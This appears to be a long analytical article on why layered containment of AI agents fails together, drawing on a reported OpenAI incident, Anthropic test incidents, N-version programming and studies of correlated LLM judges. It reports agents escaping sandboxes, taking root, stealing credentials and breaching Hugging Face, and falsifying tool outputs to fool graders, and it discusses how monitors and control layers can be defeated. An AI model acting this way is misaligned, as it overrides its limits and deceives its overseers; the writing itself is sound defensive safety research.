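On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Mowshowitz emphasizes in *What Happened* that OpenAI recognized its responsibility only at this point. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

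OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, initially denied all outbound traffic from the affected research environment, and removed Artifactory from that environment. The company later began a wider redesign. JFrog released a new version of Artifactory, whose release notes list eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

### What happened to each layer

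| Layer | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between runs | Agents exchanged messages, credentials and files | Defeated through Artifactory |
| Restrictions on internet access | Artifactory made requests that the containers could not | Defeated through Artifactory |
| Limits on Artifactory accounts | Agents became administrators before and after the rebuild | Defeated through Artifactory |
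| Trusted container images | Agents replaced a stored image under a trusted name; OpenAI found no run that used it | Defeated through Artifactory |
| Sandbox inside its virtual machine | Two agents gained root on the virtual machine | Defeated by another flaw |
| Kernel under Artifactory's container | Agents gained root through a published flaw | Defeated by another flaw |
| Production classifiers | OpenAI disabled them to measure full ability | Switched off |
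| Production instructions and action reviewer | OpenAI did not apply them to the tests | Never deployed |
| Monitors that read reasoning | OpenAI used them elsewhere | Never deployed |
| Security monitoring on June 27 | Responders identified the run and let it continue | Raised an alarm that staff did not act on |
| Block on direct outbound traffic | It refused an agent that had root on its virtual machine | Held |
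| Stored transcripts | METR found no successful edits to past entries through July 13 | Held, with false inputs in some |

The failures through Artifactory involved different weaknesses. The message board was an unplanned use of ordinary permissions, while internet access and administrator rights required software flaws. An agent could work on all of these weaknesses from the same place and use what it gained from one to attack the next. An engineer who listed them separately might have treated them as independent.

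The kernel failure was also less separate than it appears in the table. The agents first took control of the Artifactory service, then used the kernel flaw from inside its container to gain control of the whole machine.

Artifactory connected the agents to one another, to the internet and to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI calls it the agents' principal route to the public internet. It was not a single point of failure for every layer, because it did not cause the classifiers to be switched off or the decision on June 27.

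Disabling safeguards for a test is itself a source of common-mode failure. A single decision to test a model with reduced protection can remove an output filter, a set of safety instructions and a reviewer at once, and those layers are then certain to be missing. The test depends on the remaining layers much more than a product would. If those include a sandbox that the same model may be able to break, the sandbox is tested hardest when the fewest other defenses are working.

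OpenAI had a reason to disable its classifiers, which would have blocked the test. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not change the agent's score. OpenAI says it had concentrated such monitoring on internal coding work and many of its major training runs.

### Tampering with the transcripts

The agents tried hard to falsify their transcripts because they expected a grader to read them. They developed ways to make a tool return a result that did not come from the command they appeared to run. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined. In one, the agent appeared to ask for one word, but the transcript showed the tool returning another.

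OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Agents probably altered some results before the system logged them, and did not alter the stored log itself, which would explain the apparent conflict with METR's finding.

Storing transcripts outside the container protects them from later changes, and agents that edited the log files inside their containers did not affect the transcripts that METR received. But a runtime monitor still relies on the container for some of its information. If an agent controls the program that returns a tool's output, the monitor can receive false output even if nobody has altered the log.

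The damage appears to have been small. All the false results METR found were obvious tests, and the steps agents took to set them up were visible in the same transcripts. METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. It also noted that most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because of container resets.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says its product safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It tested several of them after the incident, and the results differ in what they can show.

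The production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses. But ExploitGym requires working attacks, so a classifier that flags them would also flag an agent that stayed within its task. This result suggests that the classifiers would have stopped the test altogether, and it provides little evidence about whether they can distinguish an authorized attack from an escape.

OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's products use, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of its original level. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary, and attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

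A hundredfold reduction would be a large improvement, but the number of agents matters too. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. If the reduction applied evenly, about seven would have remained, and a single agent had been enough to find and share the Hugging Face credentials. But seven agents could not have divided up the work as 700 did, so the attack might have stalled.

OpenAI also tested transcripts from the incident with its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent can take them. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI does not say how many transcripts it tested or how often the reviewer would have stopped harmless work.

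Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

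METR did not check these claims, although it thought it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Even if the claim about monitoring is correct, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The port-scan alert of June 27 came two weeks before the breach, and an OpenAI team had seen the message board a month before that. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have helped more on June 27 than a better monitor would have.

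### An ordinary failure or a new one?

OpenAI describes the agents' behavior as misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended, and attributes it to an unusual combination of circumstances: some tasks were impossible, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their original goals. The company concludes that security defenses must be independent of one another and that nobody should assume any single control is fully reliable.

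Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a "classic security isolation/segregation failure". He considers it reasonable to give each run a container and control its network separately, but thinks it was a mistake to place a service with internet access inside the boundary, where every agent could reach it. He points out that browser makers have long assumed attackers will eventually break a sandbox, and have designed other defenses to limit the damage.

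Much of the evidence supports Horatau. The first message board required no exploit, and leftover key material helped agents regain access after an earlier compromise. These are familiar errors that an investigator could explain without mentioning AI. Horatau also argues that almost every supposed demonstration of the models' ability resulted from both the model and its environment.

But the environment does not explain everything. OpenAI closed a known route on July 6, and agents had found another by July 8. They found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product and combined them with a kernel flaw and stolen credentials. A company could make the same design error and go years without trouble if its users did not want to attack the package service. Horatau's partial answer is that OpenAI should have expected attacks from a model it had trained to find and exploit flaws.

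In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with what he sees as OpenAI's view that the problem is mostly prosaic. He points out that staff who saw the message board several times neither stopped the work nor told their superiors. He also notes that at least one model in the July 19 attack was in the same class as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, although that model was not the release version. He objects that OpenAI's report includes almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning, which makes it hard to judge why either group acted as it did.

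OpenAI's training data gives this view some support. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to complete their tasks. Better separation would have blocked the routes they used in July, but it would not have changed this tendency. A model that has the tendency is likely to search its next environment for anything the defensive layers share.

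IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. That reading fits the weeks after May 26 especially well. The segregation failure explains how several layers could fail together, while the response failure explains why agents had so long to exploit it. The models' persistence explains why they found the weakness and returned to it after a repair. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but only better separation would have made the layers less dependent on one another.

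### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models did not have to defeat a network restriction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation.

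The misconfiguration therefore weakened two defenses. It removed the isolation that should have kept an attack inside the test. It also made the instructions false, which affected the model's judgment about what was safe. A model that would refuse to attack a real company has much less reason to refuse if it believes the company is imaginary.

In a fault tree, this misconfiguration would appear under both defenses, as the kernel did under all four layers of the example stack. A monitor that relied on the test's description could also mistake a real intrusion for a successful exercise.

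Anthropic did not regard the false instructions as a full excuse. It judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Some of the models' information did not come from the faulty description, so their judgment could have been a partly independent defense if they had given that evidence more weight.

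The contrast with the OpenAI case affects how a developer should estimate the risk. OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit flaws, so their chance of escaping depended heavily on their skill. A misconfiguration can remove the boundary before the test begins, however capable the model is. The model's ability then affects how much harm it can do outside.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which agents behaved in unsanctioned ways during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic does not count it among its four. METR links to the institute's report when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents. OpenAI believes its own agents developed the habit from training in teamwork. A similar board among another company's agents suggests that the risk is not confined to Artifactory or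 to one company's training methods.

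## When the layers share a design or a model

Layers can fail together because they share infrastructure or because they make the same mistakes. In the example stack, a kernel flaw can disable both the filter and the monitor, and the company could protect the monitor by moving it to another host. But both layers also consult the same LLM judge. Even if the company gave each layer its own copy of the judge, in separate data centers with separate credentials, the copies would still approve mostly the same harmful actions because they are the same model.

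The usual remedy for shared mistakes is diversity, which means using different designs, teams, suppliers or methods so that layers do not share flaws. Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about how much it helps, and researchers recently repeated one of their experiments with AI models.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight, destroying four scientific satellites. The rocket had two separate units for measuring its motion, one active and one running as a spare, but both ran the same software.

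That software came from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number never exceeded that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly, and the number grew too large. The conversion caused an error the program did not handle, and the active unit shut down. The spare had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The flight computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

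The official inquiry found that the routine served no purpose after liftoff and that the designers had planned mainly for random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to a spare makes sense when a circuit breaks, because the spare's circuit probably still works, but it doesn't help when both units contain the same programming error.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An engineer might respond by having a second team write the spare's software. N-version programming extends this idea to several teams, who work from the same specification without consulting one another. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Proponents of the method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

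John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs.

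A later analysis by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of error, chiefly in geometric calculations, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). The programs failed together because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard, not because they had copied from one another.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment lacked the strict development rules and thorough testing that the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed to settle whether the method was worth using. Both points can be right, because more testing would probably have removed many of the faults without making the remaining ones independent. The faults that survive testing may be the ones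 that everybody overlooks.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone is enough to make separately written programs fail together.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaging θ(x) over all the inputs that the program will receive gives the failure rate of a typical version, E[θ]. Now choose two versions whose authors worked separately. On any particular input, one version's failure does not affect the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

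P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of variance. If the two versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate equal to the squared average failure rate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Because variance is never negative, the versions fail together at least as often as they would under independence. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

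Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1 percent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average version then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Two versions picked at random both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, on average, or 0.25 percent of all inputs. That is 100 times the 0.0025 percent (0.005²) expected if their failures were independent. The rate is higher because versions fail only on hard inputs, so when one has failed, the other has a 50 percent chance of failing too.

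With four versions, the joint failure rate is 0.0625 percent, a million times the predicted rate. Each added version still halves the rate here, whereas in the beta-factor model extra layers soon stop helping.

A company that tests its layers one at a time learns only each layer's average miss rate. If two filters each miss 0.5 percent of harmful replies, their separate scores will be the same whether those misses are random or concentrated in the same 1 percent of harmful replies.

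### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that every team works in the same way. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two deliberately different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

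Suppose each method in the earlier example has its own 1 percent of hard inputs and fails on half of them. If the two sets do not overlap, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of each set also belongs to the other, they fail together on 0.025 percent of all inputs. That is ten times the rate expected if failures were independent, but a tenth of the rate for two versions that find the same inputs hard.

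*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this equation to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. One of the main standards for independent software checking defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies could meet that standard and still use the same model, or models that learned from the same public code. Choosing a different supplier therefore removes only some of what the developer and the checker share.

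Ghanem therefore proposes testing a given builder and checker by comparing how often the checker misses flaws from the builder with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 30 percent of the builder's flaws and 10 percent of the others, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the two share blind spots. The same test applies to human reviewers, who are no longer independent of the model if they read its verdict before forming an opinion. Ghanem treats the larger claim, that models which build, defend and attack software will all fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

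Using different methods also cannot correct a mistake in the instructions that all the layers follow. If a company's written policy wrongly permits an action, the action will get past a signature check, a filter and a monitor that each apply the policy perfectly.

### Forty-eight versions from coding agents

Coding agents make it easy to produce many versions of a program, so Ron and colleagues used them to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the same missile specification, and 48 of the attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

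In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The excess was larger within each language. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected.

Most of the trouble came from one geometric error. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so those programs gave the wrong answer. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

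A few other disagreements came from the specification. Some programs measured an angle in a way that is mathematically equivalent to the reference program's method but gives a different answer under the specification's rounding rule. In this experiment, a failure is any disagreement with the reference program, so not every failure is a mistake.

Diversity still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the errors of unusual programs but not the error that many programs shared. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, and a group failing whenever it contained at least two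 of them.

Any one layer of a containment stack can usually block an action without a majority vote. If any one program in a group could likewise reject the majority's answer, about 5 percent of the groups would fail on those 419 inputs, compared with 31 percent under voting. There would also be more false alarms.

The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination, so another problem might give quite different figures. Still, it is good evidence that changing the supplier and programming language does not by itself produce the kind of difference Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

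### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

A text-matching rule and a language model differ much more than two language models do. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether this difference makes their errors more independent. The study used 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands and file changes, each labeled with whether a safety system should allow it, warn about it or block it. Yang measured miss rates on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

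The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The four LLM judges were GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each layer received the text of an action and returned a verdict without seeing the others' verdicts.

Two of the Claude judges each missed 10.5 percent of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rule layer missed 13.4 percent of the actions, but only 1.3 percent got past both it and one of those judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent.

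Yang converts such results into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, then

n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is about 1.3, which means the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1. This is slightly above 2 because they missed actions together a little less often than independence predicts, which could easily be chance.

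The measure is lowest when a stack's best layer catches everything that the others catch. This minimum is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates and higher if they do not. A score of 1.6 would therefore show little benefit from combining two layers if their minimum was 1.5.

The results also depend on whether a fourth verdict, review, which sends an action to a person, counts as a catch or a miss. The figures above count it as a catch. Yang's stricter count treats it as a miss, because nothing would have stopped the action in a system with no human reviewer. GPT-5.5 returned this verdict on 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4 percent on the first count and 9.8 percent on the stricter one. The choice of count reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The table uses the stricter count.

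| Stack | Harmful actions that all layers missed, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27–53 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge (four pairs) | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two independent layers. Adding the rule layer reduced the number of cases that every layer missed from 19 to two, although two is too few for a precise estimate. The errors of a judge from a third supplier, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges' errors about as much as the Claude models' errors overlapped with one another.

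A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a stack. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent on the stricter count. The new rules added nothing to any stack of three judges, because the judges had already caught the extra actions those rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of harmful actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

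### Limits of the rule layer

The rule layer did much worse on unfamiliar material. It missed about 6 percent of harmful actions in each of two collections that its developers had used to tune or patch it. It missed 52.9 percent in a third collection, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other subjects the rules did not address. Even a layer that is fully independent of a judge can therefore let through about half of what the judge misses.

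Yang had developed the rule layer and all three collections in earlier work, so a test on another team's collection is especially useful. That collection contained 598 risky commands. All three Claude judges rated 558 of them, and each layer missed most of those 558. The misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would fit this result, since commands that are hard for every kind of layer make even very different methods fail together. In the main study, Yang attributed between 32 and 62 percent of the judges' excess joint misses to shared difficulty, depending on the method of measurement, and concluded that the data could not determine the true share.

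Yang also does not claim that rules and judges are independent. The study found no connection between their errors in the main data, but the estimates were too uncertain for a formal test to establish independence. The study included no attacker who adapted to the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one judge in the study, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field recording the model's name. A similar substitution could leave a company that pays for two different judges unknowingly using the same model for both.

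### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which Yang and Ghanem cite, suggests that the judges' overlap is common among language models. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

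After correcting for chance agreement, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favors models similar to itself. If this trend continues, replacing a judge with a more capable one could lower the miss rate but make the judge less useful as a check on another advanced model.

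Panels of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026) reports in *Nine judges, two effective votes* that, because of correlated errors, a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Kohli and Yang use different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Sharing a model can also correlate the failures of layers that are not judges. Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) studied seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The defenses included text filters, a safety classifier and tools that read the model's internal activity. In all fifteen pairs they could measure, the two defenses tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 (0 means no association). Yang notes that every measured defense depended on the same target model. The rule layer in Yang's study used no model output, which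 may be one reason its errors overlapped so little with the judges' errors.

### Seven alignment techniques

Developers also try to make the model itself safe, so that an agent is less likely to attempt harm in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the techniques for doing this would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven:

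- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's judgments, based on written principles.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the imperfect judgments of a weaker supervisor.
- Iterated distillation and amplification builds a stronger system from a person's work with weaker AI assistants.
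- Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai then consider seven general conditions under which such techniques might fail. One is that developers are unwilling to accept a "safety tax", such as a loss of performance. Competitive pressure could lead a company to drop several expensive safeguards at once, even if they are technically very different. Another is a sudden jump in AI ability beyond the level at which a technique works.

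Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, but that the overlap varies enough to make some research directions more valuable than others. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. Suppose the existing technique fails in 10 percent of cases. Adding one that fails in 5 percent, all of them among those same cases, leaves a joint failure rate of 5 percent. Adding one that fails in 20 percent, independently of the first, leaves 2 percent. Yang's extra cloud rules illustrate the same point, because they improved a layer without improving the stack.

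Dung and Mai reason about how each technique might fail but do not measure how often it does, so their comparison is more useful for identifying possible shared causes of failure than for estimating a joint failure rate. Some of the techniques are also hard to combine. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and changes to internal representations all fit the usual way of building language models, but Scientist AI would need a new training process.

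### Siren and combined safeguards

Anthropic has tested several safeguards both separately and together. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives Claude models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. A file, credential or other resource outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the weakened sandboxes run inside a stronger outer one, so the tests cannot affect real systems.

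Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios. Without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, the newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of them. In 0.6 to 1.6 percent, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 25.8 percent for the older Mythos 5.

Anthropic tried three safeguards. One was describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions, which reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent, depending on the model. Another was a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. The tool alone lowered the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*).

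The third safeguard was auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100 percent of misuse cases when Anthropic replayed them, up from the 83 percent of overeager actions the company had reported earlier in the year. The two tests covered different behavior, and Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the higher figure may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

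With all three safeguards, the models reached outside in 0 to 3.7 percent of scenarios. Misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent, about two scenarios, in Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards fail independently. The published results for the separate safeguards use different measures, so nobody can multiply them and compare the product with the combined result. The sandbox rules alone also cut the newest models' rate of reaching outside to about 2 percent or less, leaving the other two safeguards few failures to prevent.

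Zero misuse in about 1,700 scenarios is also compatible with a true misuse rate of nearly 0.2 percent, even if every scenario were an independent random trial. The scenarios combine a smaller number of sandboxes, tasks and temptations, so the real uncertainty is greater.

In five of the six models, removing instructions that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points. A company that copies one set of instructions to thousands of agents could therefore make all of them more likely to reach outside.

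Faisal concludes that clear rules are more effective than any barrier. Anthropic is more cautious and, according to 杨, warns that these measures cannot replace a properly configured and patched sandbox. The agent has to follow the sandbox rules and choose to use the reporting tool, so both would fail if it disregarded its instructions.

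## Whether one exploit can defeat every layer

One exploit is enough to defeat a whole stack of defenses if four conditions hold at once:

- Dependence: every layer needs the same component.
- Control: whoever controls that component can falsify each layer's input, change its verdict or cancel its enforcement.
- Reach: the contained agent can get at the component and knows a flaw that gives it control.
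- Delay: nothing outside the component stops the agent before it does harm.

If all four conditions hold, the number and quality of the layers make no difference. An engineer can check dependence and control on a design diagram. Reach and delay are harder to judge because they depend on undiscovered flaws and on how fast people react.

### The four conditions in the example stack

The host's kernel meets the dependence condition because all four layers run on that host. It also meets the control condition because an attacker inside the kernel can corrupt or bypass every layer.

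All four layers still work until the agent takes over the host, so the agent has to get its exploit past them first. After the takeover, a few things outside the host can still act.

| Layer | Chance to stop the exploit beforehand | What can still act from outside afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Static analysis may reject the script that carries the exploit | The orchestrator can stop sending jobs to the host |
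| Execution constraint | The profile may forbid the system call that the flaw requires | Nothing, unless a firewall elsewhere also limits the host's traffic |
| Output filter | The judge may reject the model's reply before it becomes a script | The provider can stop answering the agent |
| Runtime monitor | It may flag unusual system calls in time | Staff can consult the orchestrator's and the provider's records |

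The fault tree for this stack gave the kernel a failure probability of 0.001, as if the layers had no influence on it. When the agent itself launches the exploit, that probability is the chance that the agent has a working exploit multiplied by the chance that all four layers let the attempt through. If those chances are 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, the result is again 0.001. The layers therefore have one good chance to stop the exploit, but they are bad at doing so, as Copy Fail showed when it got past Kubernetes' standard restrictions.

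A second kernel between the agent and the host makes an exploit less likely to reach the host, though perhaps by less than engineers had hoped. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of an ordinary virtual machine. The tester blames the amount of code exposed to the agent, and notes that even running the machine with a display adds code that an attacker can exploit.

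The orchestrator's control plane also meets the dependence and control conditions, but it runs on a second machine, so the agent would need a way into that machine or an administrator's credential. The proxy and the judge don't meet the dependence condition because neither serves all four layers.

The agent's model runs at an outside provider, which could end the agent's planning by refusing to answer. But the provider would first have to learn that something was wrong, and a program already running on the host would keep running.

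### Preventing harm and noticing it

Verification, the execution constraint and the output filter all give their verdicts before the action happens, so the agent gains nothing by being quick. A monitor often gives its verdict afterward. It then prevents harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm),

where the left side adds up the time people or programs need to notice the agent, decide what to do and stop it, and the right side is the time the agent needs to do the damage.

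An agent can stop a monitor from detecting anything. It can also act faster than the response to a monitor that works, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19, when hours passed between an accurate alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

A monitor's value therefore depends on how long the harm takes. VMScape reports a leak rate of 32 bytes per second, at which an attacker copies a 32-byte key in one second and a gigabyte of customer records in about a year. Nobody could interrupt the theft of the key, but a monitor that detected the theft of the records within a week would save nearly all of them.

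If a separate machine monitors for regular reports, a missing report can serve as a warning. False reports that arrive on time are worse because they look like normal operation. Concealment by an agent has already been reported. *When the Agent Is the Adversary* analyzes containment in light of an April 2026 disclosure that a frontier model had escaped its sandbox, taken unauthorized actions and hidden its changes to a project's version history.

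### What a correct check leaves open

An attacker can get around the verification layer without finding a flaw in the proof, by changing the program or violating the proof's assumptions. A valid mathematical proof has no miss rate, but it establishes only that a particular program has a particular property if those assumptions are true.

Suppose the checker proves that a script never contacts the network. If someone alters the script after the check, or the script loads a package that the checker never examined, the proof is still correct but doesn't guarantee that the running code stays off the network. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Copy Fail opened such a gap by changing the in-memory copy of a file.

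A check can also work correctly and still pass a malicious file. Rotifer's *LiteLLM Was Poisoned* describes how a compromised scanner stole publishing credentials, which led to two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models and has 95 million monthly downloads. Hash verification, which compares a file's fingerprint with the published one, passed, presumably because the published fingerprint came from the malicious file.

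In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, proved that its code matched its specification. They assumed that the compiler, some hand-written low-level code and the processor all behaved correctly. Later proofs removed some of those assumptions, but a proof about what instructions compute does not cover processors that leak data through timing, a flaw that the Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploited. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar gaps in three formally verified distributed systems. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

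Someone also has to state the right property to prove. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert. The property "this script is harmless" lacks even the fairly clear definition that an attack on a cipher has.

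A proof about a sandbox also assumes that the sandbox is configured as specified. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic attributes the internet access in its misconfigured tests to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. A proof that nothing can leave a sandbox with no network connection would have been valid, but it would not have applied to those tests because the sandbox had a connection.

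Checks also go out of date during a long task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, objects that OpenAI relied on a static assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test. An agent that works for days can acquire new capabilities, and Alabi would reassess it each time it does.

Proofs are most useful when they cover the shared component. A proof that a script is harmless covers only that script, but a proof that a hypervisor keeps its virtual machines apart would make every agent running on it less likely to reach the other layers, as long as the assumptions about hardware and configuration hold.

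### Failures that an attacker chooses

The beta-factor model and Eckhardt and Lee's equation both average over cases that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send. In the earlier example, two versions failed together on 0.25 percent of all inputs, but an attacker who knows which inputs are hard and sends only those succeeds 25 percent of the time. An attacker who finds one input that both of a company's installed filters miss can also reuse it.

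Statistical independence is weaker protection than it sounds. Two independent filters that each miss 5 percent of harmful replies will together miss one in 400. That is a good result against ordinary traffic, but only a small obstacle to an attacker who can try a few thousand variations.

Attackers choose the place as well. In a fault tree, the probabilities of rare alternative routes roughly add up. For an attacker with a plan, what counts is the cheapest route:

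cost of defeating the stack = the smallest total cost of any minimal cut set.

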